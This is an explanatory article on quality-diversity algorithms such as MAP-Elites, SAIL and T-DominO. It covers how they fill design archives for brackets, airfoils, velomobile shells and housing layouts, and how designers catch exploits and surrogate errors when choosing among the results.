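# Human choice among the solutions of illumination algorithms: exploits, review burden and comparison with preference feedback

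## What does an illumination algorithm give a designer, and why is the choice left to a person?

An illumination algorithm is a search method that returns many good solutions to a problem, varying in properties that the user chooses beforehand. Ordinary optimization returns only the best solution it found. Engineers have tried illumination algorithms on wing sections, car mirrors and walking robots. Usually the computer produces hundreds or thousands of designs, and a person chooses among them. This assumes that the person will notice when a design scores well but is bad. How reliably they do depends first on what the algorithm shows them.

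Mouret and Clune (2015) named this family of algorithms in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* and published the first detailed description of MAP-Elites, its most widely used member. Other researchers call the family quality-diversity algorithms. *DEI* (2026), a paper on evolving small programs that battle inside a computer's memory, still calls MAP-Elites the canonical method.

### How MAP-Elites fills an archive

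Before the search starts, the user chooses a fitness function, which is the automatic score used to compare solutions, and a short list of features, which are measured properties such as height or weight. MAP-Elites divides the range of each feature into intervals, which together form a grid of bins. The highest-scoring solution found so far in a bin is that bin's elite. The grid and the solutions in it are called the archive, or map.

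Unlike an objective, a feature doesn't require anyone to say which of its values is better. Mouret and Clune give an example from earlier soft-robot research that Clune worked on. The team wanted robots with more of a stiff, bone-like material, but the search rarely produced them. Rewarding bone in the fitness function might have led to far too much of it, and nobody knew how much to ask for. If the amount of bone is a feature, the search can return the best robot at each level, and the researchers can look at the whole range.

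The algorithm itself is short:

1. Generate some random solutions, each a list of parameters. Measure the fitness and features of each one and put it in its bin. Where several land in one bin, keep the best.
2. Pick an elite at random and make a copy with random changes (mutation), sometimes mixing in parameters from a second elite.
3. Measure the fitness and features of the copy.
4. If its bin is empty, store it there. If the bin has an elite, keep whichever of the two scores higher and discard the other.
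5. Repeat from step 2 until the time or computing budget runs out.

Suppose an engineer wants a metal bracket to hold up a shelf. The fitness function is the load, in kilograms, that a simulated bracket carries before it bends. The features are weight and cost, each divided into three intervals, which makes nine bins. The numbers below show the load each elite carries, and the arrows mark two changes.

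| | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | empty → 15 | 30 | 55 |
| Medium weight | 25 | 40 → 48 | 60 |
| Heavy | 20 | 45 | empty |

The program copies the medium-weight, low-cost bracket (25 kg) and trims some metal off the copy. The copy is now light as well as cheap, and it carries 15 kg. It is the weakest bracket in the grid, but the program keeps it because its bin was empty. Next, the program copies the heavy, medium-cost bracket (45 kg), and a random change gives the copy a thinner plate with a better shape. This copy weighs less, so it belongs in the middle bin. It carries 48 kg and the elite already there carries 40 kg, so it replaces the old elite, which the program deletes. The parent stays in its own bin because it never competed with its offspring. If a third new bracket had been light, of medium cost and able to carry 28 kg, it would have lost to the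 30 kg elite in its bin and been discarded.

Mouret and Clune credit Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley with the idea of local competition, in which each solution should only have to beat others of its own type. Lehman and Stanley compared a single contest for all types to racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers.

The engineer cannot directly request a heavy, expensive bracket to fill a gap in the grid. The search changes descriptions of brackets (lengths, thicknesses, angles), and nobody knows which bin a description belongs to until the result is measured. A bin may stay empty because no such design can exist or because the search has not found one, and the map does not show which.

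Real grids are much larger. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) used MAP-Elites to collect ways of walking for a simulated six-legged robot. One million evaluations filled 10,670 bins, or 68% of the map, while random sampling filled 38%. The variety also seems to help the search. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites in a neural-network problem, they found ancestors in many regions of the map. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites also found better single networks than a conventional evolutionary algorithm that searched only for the best one. They presented those results as preliminary, and they suspect that this problem misleads any search that only follows improvements, so the advantage may not carry over to brackets or wings.

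Illumination algorithms need a lot of computation. *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2018) reports that producing the full collection of robot gaits took twenty million evaluations, which is infeasible when one airflow simulation takes hours. The paper proposes SAIL, which runs most of the search on a statistical model of the simulator that needs little computation.

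### One optimum, a Pareto front, an archive

A search for the single strongest bracket would return the one that carries 60 kg. An engineer who also cares about weight and cost would more likely use multi-objective optimization, which looks for the Pareto front, the set of solutions that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. If the objectives are load, weight and cost, and brackets in the same row count as equally heavy and those in the same column as equally expensive, six of the eight brackets are on the front. The heavy, low-cost bracket (20 kg) is not, because a lighter one at the same price carries 25 kg. Neither is the heavy, medium-cost one (45 kg), now that a lighter one carries 48 kg. The archive keeps both, which is useful only if the engineer wants a heavy bracket for a reason outside the objectives, such as damping vibration.

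*An Analysis of Phenotypic Diversity in Multi-Solution Optimization* (Hagg, Preuss and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which a multi-objective algorithm and a quality-diversity algorithm differed widely in the variety of designs they found. The designs were eight-sided polygons with 16 parameters. The multi-objective algorithm tried to make the area large and the circumference small, a problem whose exact solutions are known to be circles of various sizes. The quality-diversity algorithm used area and circumference as features and symmetry as its fitness function. With 400 solutions each, the multi-objective set was the least varied and the quality-diversity set the most, though the quality-diversity set still included some shapes close to the ideal circles. A third method, which searched for many separate peaks of the fitness function, found less variety than the quality-diversity algorithm,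 but all its shapes were perfectly symmetric, so the extra variety came with some loss of quality. The experimenters deliberately picked objectives that give a Pareto front with little variety, so the test shows that such a front can be nearly useless for exploration but not how often this happens in practice. According to Gaier and colleagues, it can be expected when the objectives do not conflict, because the front then shrinks to a few similar designs.

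Hagg and colleagues therefore advise using a Pareto method when one wants to optimize all the criteria, and quality diversity when one is still unsure about that, for instance in the first phase of a design. Hagg, Gaier and colleagues (2025) come to much the same view for airflow problems in *Full Domain Analysis in Fluid Dynamics*. The two methods are also less distinct than they were. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) describes a version of MAP-Elites that stores a Pareto front in every bin, which gives the user more to look at. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recasts the search for an archive as a multi-objective problem, with a great many objectives spread over the feature space.

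### Seeing the options first

Both kinds of output suit a way of working that Balling named "design by shopping" in 1999. *Graphical Support Adapted to Designers for the Selection of an Optimal Solution* (Abi Akle, Minel and Yannou, 2015) reports that Balling had noticed designers were unsatisfied with the textbook procedure, in which they state the problem, build a model and run the optimizer. This procedure makes them fix their preferences before they have seen any solutions. Shoppers first look at what there is, learn what is feasible and what it costs them, and then find out what they want.

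The best-known evidence that professionals work like this is an interview study from Autodesk, which sells design software. For *Parameters Tell the Design Story*, Bradner, Iorio and Davis (2014) interviewed 18 people who used optimization tools professionally, 15 in architecture and 3 in manufacturing. The interviews lasted one and a half to three hours. Most took place at the interviewee's workplace, and five were by telephone with a shared screen. The researchers transcribed the recordings and coded them by grounded theory, a method that derives its categories from the transcripts instead of testing a hypothesis.

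Many of the interviewees started from the top-scoring design. They used the tools most in the earliest, conceptual phase and regarded the computed optimum as a sort of napkin sketch. On one high-rise project, the people who worked on the building's appearance started from the structurally best form. Interviewees also returned repeatedly to plots of the Pareto front to pick out solutions that looked interesting. However, one interviewee rejected the approach altogether, arguing that an architect who produces 1,200 variations has become a programmer, and others found the plots hard to read.

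The study is good evidence that this practice exists, but weak evidence of how common it is, because it does not report how many of the 18 worked this way. Bradner and colleagues call the early use of optimizers contrary to their expectations, yet they also write that they had learned of it from architects and engineers before the study began. They did not assess the quality of the resulting designs. The interviews also predate the general description of MAP-Elites and concern tools that produced parametric variations and Pareto plots, so extending the findings to archives is an inference. *Prototype Discovery using Quality-Diversity* (Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck, 2018) makes that inference explicitly by applying design by shopping to the output of a quality-diversity search. It adds that having thousands of solutions can make choosing harder.

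### Why not let the program choose?

The program has a score for every elite, so it could return the one with the highest score. That would be sensible where all the criteria are numbers and their weights are agreed. Abi Akle and colleagues had 30 volunteers from scientific teams choose among 40 cars, with the names removed, for three imaginary buyers who each cared about five measured quantities. On a scale where 1 is the best car if all five count equally, the average choice scored between 0.86 and 0.89, depending on the type of chart. A program applying the same formula would have scored 1 every time. Some of the shortfall may be disagreement about the weights, but nothing in the result suggests that people add anything when the formula is complete.

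The argument for leaving the choice to a person is that the formula omits some criteria. Some are hard to formalize. Gaier and colleagues mention aesthetics, and a structural engineer in the Bradner study remarked that slight variations in form look "either elegant or fat" to a designer. *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity* (Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck, 2019) adds that other criteria are easy to formalize but unknown at the start, and that architects in particular look for good solutions that will remain good if the objectives change halfway through.

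This argument is sound, but people sometimes draw a stronger conclusion from it. The 2018 paper on prototypes states that design decisions rest on the engineer's intuition and cannot be automated. *Evolutionary systems for quality and diversity*, from SensiLab, a research group at Monash University, also says that aesthetics remain hard to measure, but it describes a system for line drawings that estimates aesthetic quality from an individual designer's preferences. If such estimates become good enough, a person will still have to supply the preferences but will not need to look at every drawing.

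The other argument is about error. Gaier and colleagues write that pure optimization may lead to designs that "overfit" the objectives, meaning that they suit the formula better than they suit the job. A designer could use expert knowledge to see that a design with a lower score is better. Unlike the first argument, which relies on the designer's authority over their own taste, this is an empirical claim. Only testing can show whether designers recognize overfitted designs, and how often. The paper's introduction gives the claim as a reason for wanting archives, but the experiments measure only the algorithm, in evaluations used and performance reached, and do not test designers' judgment.

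The claim requires more than it seems to, because the replacement rule can delete a sound design before an engineer sees it. Suppose the bracket simulator ignores the strain around the screw holes, and the search finds a medium-weight, medium-cost bracket with almost no metal there. It scores 70 kg, so the program puts it in the middle bin and deletes the sound design that scored 48 kg. An engineer who notices the flaw cannot recover the deleted design and has to choose one from a neighboring bin. If removing metal around the holes raises scores in every bin, the neighboring designs will have the same flaw. The human check therefore works only if a sound design survives somewhere in the archive and the engineer looks at it and prefers it despite its score.

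### What counts as an exploit

The bracket with no metal around its screws is an exploit, meaning a solution that scores well through a flaw or gap in the fitness function, simulator or model but does not do what the designer wanted. This definition follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which uses the term in its title for behavior that satisfies the literal objective without achieving its purpose. In the paper's example, a robot arm was rewarded for the height of the underside of a red block, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

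Designers also reject designs for reasons other than exploits, and a study of whether they catch exploits has to distinguish between these reasons. The light, low-cost bracket that carries 15 kg is a poor design with an accurately low score, and it is in the archive because the algorithm has found nothing better for its bin. Designers may also reject a bracket as a matter of taste. It may be strong, cheap and correctly scored but look clumsy to one engineer, even though a colleague might happily build it.

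Surprising designs that work are harder to tell from exploits, because they too have high scores and look wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers whose algorithms surprised them. It separates stories about faulty fitness functions and software bugs from those in which the search found a better answer than anyone expected. In one story, MAP-Elites found a way for a robot to walk on its elbows. This is a discovery if the aim was to cross the floor, but closer to an exploit if the aim was to learn how to use the feet. Krakovna and colleagues place such cases on a spectrum and say that there is no objective way to separate the desirable end from the undesirable one. Lehman and colleagues also note that surprise depends on the observer, so a design that surprises one engineer may be familiar to another.

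A rejection alone is therefore poor evidence that a design is flawed. An engineer who passes over an odd-looking bracket may have caught an exploit or thrown away the best design in the archive. To find out which, somebody has to say what the bracket was for and then measure it again by a method that doesn't share the first measurement's flaw, such as a more accurate simulation or a test with a real weight on a real shelf.

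## How does surrogate-assisted illumination fill the map for an airfoil or a vehicle shell?

Surrogate-assisted illumination (SAIL) fills the map with predicted scores because simulating every candidate would take too long. Gaier and colleagues estimate that 100,000 simulations of a bicycle shell, a modest number for MAP-Elites, would take more than four months. SAIL needed only 1,000, which took just over a day. SAIL trained a statistical model, called a surrogate, on those results and used it to score all the other candidates. The designer gets a full map much sooner but has to trust the predictions or check them.

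### From the first samples to the finished map

SAIL starts with a small set of designs spread evenly across the parameter space, where the parameters are the numbers that describe a shape. It chooses these designs with a Sobol sequence, a standard method for placing points without leaving large gaps. It then simulates each design and records its score.

From these results it builds a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the score of a new design from the scores of similar ones. For a new design x the model gives two numbers. One is μ(x), the predicted score. The other is σ(x), the standard deviation, which expresses how uncertain the prediction is. In the simplest version, the similarity of two designs is k = exp(−½d²), where d is the distance between their parameters. Identical designs have a similarity of 1, designs at distance 1 have 0.61, and designs at distance 3 have only 0.01.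 The predictions are then

μ(x) = **k**ᵀK⁻¹**f** and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**

Here **f** is the list of simulated scores, **k** is the list of similarities between the new design and each simulated one, and K is the table of similarities among the simulated designs. The term k(x, x), the new design's similarity to itself, is 1.

Suppose the program has simulated only one design, which scored 2 points above average. K is then 1. For a new design at distance 1, the prediction is 0.61 × 2, or about 1.2 points above average, with σ = √(1 − 0.61²), or about 0.8. At distance 3, the prediction is almost exactly average and σ is almost 1, because the one simulation gives almost no information about a shape that different. SAIL also fits a weight for each parameter, since a small change in one may matter more than a large change in another.

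The next step is an ordinary run of MAP-Elites, except that candidates compete for their bins on a quantity called the upper confidence bound instead of on simulated fitness:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

The user sets κ (kappa), which determines how much uncertainty counts in a design's favor. Suppose two airfoils belong in the same bin and a higher score is better:

| | μ | σ | UCB with κ = 1 | UCB with κ = 0.5 |
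|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil A | 4.8 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.85 |
| Airfoil B | 4.6 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Airfoil A has the better prediction, but with κ = 1 the program keeps B because it might turn out to be much better than predicted. With κ = 0.5 it keeps A. In *BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search*, Kent, Gaier and colleagues (2023) re-ran SAIL on several problems and settled on κ = 3.7, which favors uncertain designs far more strongly.

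This run produces the acquisition map, a collection of designs worth simulating. SAIL picks bins spread evenly across it, simulates the elites in them (ten per round in the experiments below), adds the results to its data and retrains the model. Even if airfoil B scores only 4.5 in the simulator, the result improves predictions for all similar shapes. Spreading the simulations across the map also keeps the model usable in regions where every design is mediocre, which a designer may want to see for other reasons.

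SAIL repeats these rounds until it has used up its simulations. MAP-Elites then runs one last time, with μ(x) alone as the fitness function, to produce the prediction map. Because uncertainty no longer adds to fitness, airfoil A now scores higher than B. The simulated designs serve as the starting population, but the search can replace any of them with an unsimulated design that has a higher predicted score.

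This last step leaves some prediction errors uncorrected. In earlier rounds, the program may simulate an overrated design soon after finding it, which improves the model, but it runs no simulations after the final search. Because each bin keeps the design with the highest of many predictions, overestimates are also more likely to survive than underestimates.

Hagg (2017), in *Hierarchical Surrogate Modeling for Illumination Algorithms*, points out that an evolutionary search needs only correct rankings from its surrogate. If the model overestimates every design in a bin by the same amount, the search still selects the best one. A designer also needs accurate predicted values, because they compare designs from different bins and may use the values directly.

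### The airfoil experiment

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2017), in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, first tested SAIL on airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. Airfoils are cheap to simulate, so the team could check every prediction afterward. The aim was to reduce drag while keeping the lift and area of an existing high-performing airfoil, the RAE2822. Ten parameters described each shape, and the simulator was XFoil, a standard program for airfoils. The fitness function was

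fitness = drag score × lift penalty × area penalty

The drag score is −log(drag coefficient), so less drag gives a higher score. The lift penalty is 1 (no loss) if the airfoil has at least as much lift as the RAE2822, and (lift ÷ base lift)² if it has less. The area penalty is (1 − |area − base area| ÷ base area)⁷. An airfoil with 10% too little lift keeps 81% of its score, while one whose area is off by 10% keeps only 48%. Neither requirement is absolute, so an airfoil that falls 1% short on lift loses about 2% of its score and can still have the best score in its bin if its drag is low enough.

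During the search, SAIL measures the airfoil's area directly but predicts drag and lift with a separate Gaussian process for each. It replaces the drag score with the upper confidence bound (UCB) of the drag prediction, then multiplies the score by the predicted probability that the airfoil reaches the required lift.

The features were the height of the airfoil's highest point and its position along the airfoil. With 25 intervals each, they made 625 bins, of which 577 were reachable. The way of describing shapes could not produce an airfoil for the other 48. Both features were also parameters, which is not how the team wants designers to use SAIL, but it let them confine an ordinary optimizer to one bin at a time. The optimizer was CMA-ES, a widely used method that looks for a single best solution. They ran each method 20 times:

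| Method | Simulations per run |
|---|---|
| SAIL | 1,000 for the whole map, 50 of them for the initial designs |
| MAP-Elites | 100,000 for the whole map |
| CMA-ES | 1,000 for each bin, or 577,000 in total |
| CMA-ES with a surrogate | 100 for each bin, or 57,700 in total |

SAIL found airfoils in every bin with the number of simulations that CMA-ES needed to find a near-optimal airfoil of similar quality in one bin. In nearly half of the bins, SAIL's typical design scored within 5% of the best one from all 20 CMA-ES runs, which together used about 11.5 million simulations. MAP-Elites did worse than SAIL even with a hundred times as many simulations.

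Kent and colleagues, who include two of SAIL's three inventors, repeated the comparison with MAP-Elites and got a different result. They summed the true scores of the designs in all the bins. With 100 bins, SAIL's prediction map scored 370 and MAP-Elites scored 334 after 50,000 simulations. With 625 bins, SAIL scored 1,875 after 1,250 simulations, but MAP-Elites scored 2,059 after 50,000. The original experiment reported the median bin, while a sum also counts the worst bins and any empty ones, which may partly explain why the results differ. There is good evidence that SAIL needs few simulations, but whether it beats a much longer MAP-Elites run seems to depend on the grid and the measure.

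BOP-Elites, the newer method from Kent and colleagues, reached a total of 2,207 with the same 1,250 simulations as SAIL. It simulates one design at a time, choosing whichever is expected to add most to the total, and it learns to avoid shapes on which the simulator fails. On average it tried 83 such shapes per run, against 373 for SAIL.

When Gaier and colleagues simulated the designs in SAIL's final map, more than 90% of the drag predictions and more than 80% of the lift predictions were within 5% of the simulated value. The drag predictions are for the logarithm of drag, however, so a 5% error in them means a larger error in the drag itself. The later paper equates a score of 5 with a drag coefficient of 10⁻⁵, which implies a base-10 logarithm. A 5% error in that score is 0.25, which makes the drag wrong by a factor of about 1.8. If the logarithm is natural instead, a score of 5 corresponds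 to a more realistic drag coefficient of about 0.007, and the factor is about 1.3.

The errors in drag also clustered in a part of the map where XFoil often failed to converge, meaning that its calculation did not settle on a stable answer. SAIL discarded failed simulations and moved on to another design, so the surrogate probably had less data there. A designer choosing from that region would face a higher risk than one would expect from the overall 90%.

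Choosing simulations by UCB made the model's average squared error on the best airfoils known for each bin about ten times smaller than that of a model trained on evenly spread samples. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026), which concerns a search for one best design, similarly reports that 500 randomly sampled shapes were physically unrealistic and helped the surrogate little, while 500 from a generative model led to much better predictions.

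### The bicycle shell

The second test, designing a velomobile shell, was closer to the computationally demanding problems SAIL was built for. A velomobile is a human-powered vehicle in which the rider lies back inside a streamlined shell. Gaier and colleagues used SAIL to look for shells with little drag at 72 km/h. OpenFOAM, a general program for simulating flow in three dimensions, calculated the drag. The features were volume and curvature.

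Volume is a feature because smaller shells generally have less drag, so optimizing for drag alone favors a shell too small for a rider. The designer could instead make the space needed for the rider and machinery a constraint, but would then have to fix those dimensions before seeing any results. With volume as a feature, the map contains the best shell found at each size. The designer can ignore the unusable ones and see how much drag a little more room adds. If a shell almost fits, they can adjust it by hand.

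The team included curvature because bumps can make room for the rider's feet and knees without enlarging the whole front of the vehicle, and can reduce the effect of side winds. The record-setting Milan velomobile, for example, has bumps on its sides rather than a smooth bullet shape. The team estimated curvature from nine lines across the surface, because measuring the whole surface of millions of candidates would have taken too long.

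The experiment used two encodings, which are rules for turning a list of numbers into a shape. The parameterized encoding builds the shell from airfoil-like curves for the top, sides, front and knee ridges. The deformation encoding starts with a finished shell inside a grid of control points and bends it by moving some of the points. Both use 16 numbers and produce the same shell when every number is in the middle of its range. For each encoding, SAIL simulated 200 initial designs and then ten per round until it reached a total of 1,000, and the team repeated this 20 times.

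At the end of each run, they simulated every design in the prediction map. With both encodings, most predictions were within 5% of the simulated drag. Most errors were below 0.05 newtons for the deformation encoding and below 0.10 newtons for the parameterized one, on shells whose drag ranged from 0.8 to 5.8 newtons. This is accurate enough for a first look, but a large minority of predictions could have been worse. The airfoil figure of 90% is not directly comparable because it refers to a logarithm.

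It is less certain whether the shells were near the best possible. Running CMA-ES once in every bin would have taken about 125 days on 80 processor cores, so the team assumed that SAIL's success with airfoils would carry over to the shells. The two encodings gave shells with drag within 5% of each other in more than two-thirds of the bins, which indirectly supports this assumption. However, both searches could have missed the same better design, especially since both encodings start from the same basic shell.

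### A trend that came from the encoding

In the map from the deformation encoding, large shells had more drag when their curvature was high. The map from the parameterized encoding showed no clear disadvantage for curved shells, and volume mattered much more than curvature. A designer who saw only the first map could easily conclude that a roomy velomobile should be smooth.

Gaier and colleagues concluded that the trend was an artifact of the deformation encoding. Moving the control points within their allowed ranges could produce very few shells that were both large and strongly curved, and some bins stayed empty. The best shells in the neighboring bins had been selected from only a few candidates, so they were poor examples of how well a large, curved shell can perform.

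More simulation would not have exposed this, because the team had already simulated all the designs in OpenFOAM before comparing the maps. Each drag value was correct for its shell, and the mistake was treating those shells as the best of their type. As Hagg and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper, a search will always miss a desirable shape that its encoding cannot express, and it is hard to tell from the encoding what is missing. A second encoding helps if its limits are different. Empty bins nearby might make a designer with only one map suspicious, but, as with the brackets, the map does not show why a bin is empty.

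### What the designer can see

A designer looking at the prediction map can see the shape of every shell, and its volume and estimated curvature come from that shape, not the surrogate. The designer can immediately reject a shell that obviously has no room for a rider. A shell with enough volume may still have it in the wrong place, such as in a long tail instead of around the shoulders, and the designer can see this too.

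The map shows predicted drag as a color, so a shell that the surrogate overrates by 20% looks just like one whose prediction is exact. An aerodynamics expert might distrust a very low drag value for a blunt shape, but small differences in a curved surface can change the flow in ways that are hard to judge by eye.

Showing σ next to each prediction would help somewhat. The formula for σ uses the similarities between designs but not their simulated scores, so apart from settings fitted to the data as a whole, σ measures how far a shell is from those already simulated. It can warn of a poorly explored region, but a prediction with a small σ can still be wrong if the drag changes abruptly between two simulated shells.

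The experiments directly tested how accurate SAIL's maps are. No designers chose shells or airfoils from the maps in these experiments, so the results don't show how well people use them.

### Three layers of error

A design can disappoint for three reasons, each of which needs a different check. The surrogate may predict the simulator's results inaccurately, the simulator may model reality inaccurately, or the fitness function may leave out something the user needs.

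| Layer of error | Example with a bicycle shell | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate against simulator | The surrogate predicts 2.0 newtons of drag, but OpenFOAM gives 2.4. | Simulate the chosen design |
| Simulator against reality | OpenFOAM gives 2.0 newtons, but the finished shell has 2.4 on the road. | Build and test it |
| Objective against need | The shell really has 2.0 newtons of drag, but the rider's knees do not fit. | Expert judgment |

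Simulating the chosen design usually adds little computation, since it takes one more simulation after a thousand. Hagg and colleagues did this when they searched for floor plans that cause little wind around a high-rise. They used SPHEN, a descendant of SAIL that also predicts features that take a lot of computation to measure. With 1,000 simulations, it could score 2.25 million candidates. Acting as the designer, the researchers then generated variations of one shape and selected one with a lower predicted peak wind speed. When they simulated it, the peak was higher than predicted. This single example doesn't establish an error rate, but the drawing of the floor plan would not have revealed the error.

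This check is routine in recent work on searches for a single best design. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) describes verifying optimized designs with a fresh flow simulation, which must converge and give stable forces before the result counts. *ShapeBench* (2026), a set of test problems for aerodynamic design, uses XFoil to check whether optimized airfoils perform well or only exploit the surrogate. On one drag problem, the surrogate's error was at most 0.5% for the four best methods, so optimizing with an accurate surrogate does not always lead to exploitation.

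The check can show that the surrogate overestimated the chosen design, but it can't reveal a good design that the surrogate underestimated and the designer therefore never considered. If the chosen design fails, the designer can add the result to the data, retrain the surrogate and rebuild the map with little computation. The new map may then include a good design that the overestimated one had displaced from its bin.

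Another solution, from Kent and colleagues, is to give the designer an archive containing only simulated designs. They call this archive "risk free" because its scores and features are known, assuming that the simulator always gives the same result for the same design. Their experiments suggest that filling the archive takes about two simulations per bin. Any error in the simulator still affects the scores and features.

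In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Evolving Model Rockets*, Schrum and Crosby (2025) built designs from MAP-Elites and two of its variants. They used no surrogate, so their results concern only the step from simulation to reality. The fitness function rewarded rockets that reached a consistent altitude in different winds, and the features were altitude, stability and type of nose cone. In early trials the search favored long, thin fins, which worked well in the simulator but tend to break when made of balsa wood. Schrum and Crosby added a rule against very narrow fins and also rejected other designs that looked too fragile.

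Of 12 rockets launched once each, five came within 10 meters of their simulated altitude and three spun out of control. One of those three had a comfortable stability score in the simulator, but its small fins were attached along only a short strip of balsa and probably broke at launch, even though people had already screened the designs for fragility.

Some of this was due to construction and measurement rather than the simulator. Stiff engine hooks had forced the builders to mount the motors farther back than in the simulated designs, which made the rockets less stable, and the altitude measurements were rough. When the team rebuilt the three failed rockets more carefully, two flew and one spun out again. A physical test thus exposes errors in construction as well as in the simulator, and it may take a second test to tell them apart.

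If simulations and wind-tunnel tests measure only drag, someone who knows what a velomobile is for has to judge whether a low-drag design is too cramped. That person also has to judge the strength of the shell, which the fitness function ignores too. Gaier and colleagues note that flat areas of a thin shell can buckle at high speed or in strong wind, so an experienced designer might accept slightly more drag for a more curved shape.

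When engineers know such a requirement in advance, they can make it a constraint. *Bayesian Quality-Diversity approaches for constrained optimization problems* (Brevault and Balesdent, 2023) adds constraints to surrogate-assisted illumination and tests the method on an aircraft wing and a two-stage research rocket, assuming that engineers can run only a few hundred simulations. With the constraint in place, the designer no longer has to spot every violation by eye. However, the surrogate must also predict whether a design meets the constraint, and a shell that it wrongly predicts to be strong enough may look sound on the map.

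## How do architects and planners choose from such archives?

According to researchers at Autodesk who have used these tools on building projects, people usually pick designs by eye, then look at the scores and change what they picked. Nobody seems to have tested this on an archive. In the studies that observed designers at work, the designers used ordinary optimizers, so the evidence is only indirect. Whether people look at the shape or the numbers first matters because a building has many scores, and most of them measure something slightly different from what the client wants.

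### Why a building is harder to score than an airfoil

*T-DominO* (Gaier, Stoddart and colleagues, 2022) lists daylight, views, noise, wind, cost, open space, carbon footprint and ease of construction among the objectives of an architecture project. It also includes aesthetics and comfort, which are harder to optimize. Many of these goals conflict, and no single person can resolve the conflicts. Autodesk Research's *Autodesk @ MaRS* describes architecture as having more complex goals and more stakeholders than manufacturing.

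Stakeholders may disagree about what they want when they ask for optimization. In *Industry views on optimization in architectural and engineering practice*, Mansourimajoumerd, Berdanier and Brown interviewed six architects and seven structural engineers about what "optimization" means. Some meant improving a performance figure, while others meant saving time or money, making a design buildable, or balancing performance against looks and the client's needs. When a team is asked to optimize a building, some members may therefore start defining objective functions while others look for ways to cut costs.

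Even when everyone agrees on a goal, the program usually gets a measurable proxy for it. In *Project Discover*, Nagy, Lau and colleagues (2017) scored office layouts on "productivity", calculated from the sight lines between desks and from sources of noise, without measuring anyone's work. Autodesk Research's website seems to list the same measure as "low distraction", a more accurate name. A manager who compares two floor plans by their productivity scores could easily read too much into the difference.

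Gaier and colleagues write that objectives stand in for preferences that are often difficult or impossible to define mathematically, and that some objectives exist only to stop another from pushing designs to an extreme. A high score is therefore a reason to look at a design, but weak evidence that anyone should build it.

### A score that favors balance

MAP-Elites needs a single number to compare designs and choose which one to keep in each bin. Adding up the objectives gives such a number, but if one objective is a count of apartments and another is a fraction between 0 and 1, the count will largely determine the total unless someone chooses weights. Keeping a Pareto front in every bin avoids the weights, but Gaier and colleagues reject this option because a map is easiest to browse when each bin holds one design. They propose the Tournament Dominance Objective, or T-DominO, which favors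 designs that do fairly well on every objective.

The program compares a design with a set of other designs, which the paper calls anchor points. For each objective, the design earns one point for every anchor point that it equals or beats. The program then multiplies the counts:

T-DominO(x, A) = ∏ₙ Σₘ f(xₙ, Aₘₙ)

Here xₙ is the design's value on objective n, and Aₘₙ is the value of anchor point m on the same objective. The function f is 1 if xₙ is at least as large as Aₘₙ, and 0 otherwise.

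Suppose four housing layouts have scores out of 10 for daylight and quiet, and all four serve as anchor points. Each layout also earns a point for equaling itself.

| Layout (daylight, quiet) | Daylight count | Quiet count | T-DominO | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| (1, 9) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| (4, 4) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The plain sum gives the first three layouts the same score, but T-DominO scores (5, 5) clearly higher than the other two. It also scores the mediocre (4, 4) as highly as the bright, noisy (9, 1). Because the method only counts wins, the units don't matter, and changing the 9s to 900s would not change any score. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a huge one.

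In the full algorithm, the anchor points are the new design and the current and past elites of the bin and its neighbors. If the new design has a higher T-DominO score than the bin's current elite, it replaces that elite, and the program keeps the old elite's objective values as an anchor point. This record is necessary because the scores depend on which designs are compared. Without it, an old elite could displace its successor, and the search could cycle through the same designs.

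Gaier and colleagues compared T-DominO with NSGA-II on a mathematical problem with five objectives. NSGA-II is a standard multi-objective algorithm that tries to cover the whole Pareto front, including the extremes. They divided the range of values that NSGA-II found for each objective into quartiles. Of the designs from T-DominO, 99% were above the bottom quartile on all five objectives, compared with 25% of those from NSGA-II.

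The 25% is less damning than it looks, because it is close to what chance would produce. If a quarter of the designs fell in the bottom quartile on each objective, independently of the others, (3/4)⁵ or about 24% would avoid it on all five. With ten objectives, 6% would. A low pass rate is still a problem for someone who cares about every objective, because most of the set is useless to them. But the test measures balance, which T-DominO selects for, so it doesn't show that a person would like T-DominO's designs better.

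### A housing site in twelve pictures

The paper's case study generates layouts for a residential complex on a real site with wave function collapse, a method from video games. The method fills the site tile by tile, so that every small patch of the result also occurs in one of a few example layouts. The search fixes some tiles in advance, and a layout's offspring inherit them.

| Role | Measure | What the program calculates |
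|---|---|---|
| Objective | Ventilation | Distance from each room to the apartment's windows |
| Objective | Clearance | Space between green areas and buildings, so that trees can grow |
| Objective | Site noise | Share of the site below 50 decibels |
| Objective | Units | Number of apartments |
| Feature | Facade length | Facade tiles per apartment |
| Feature | Buildings | Number of buildings |
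| Feature | Open area | Open ground, leaving out narrow gaps between buildings |
| Constraint | Egress | Every apartment must be less than five tiles from a stair core |

A layout that meets the egress constraint always beats one that does not.

Three features make a cube of bins, which is hard to show on a screen. The program therefore makes three flat maps, one for each pair of features, and enters all the designs from the cube into each map. Designs that differ only in the third feature then compete for the same bin. Each map appears four times, colored by a different objective each time, giving twelve pictures. They show, for instance, that ventilation gets worse with fewer buildings unless the facades are longer.

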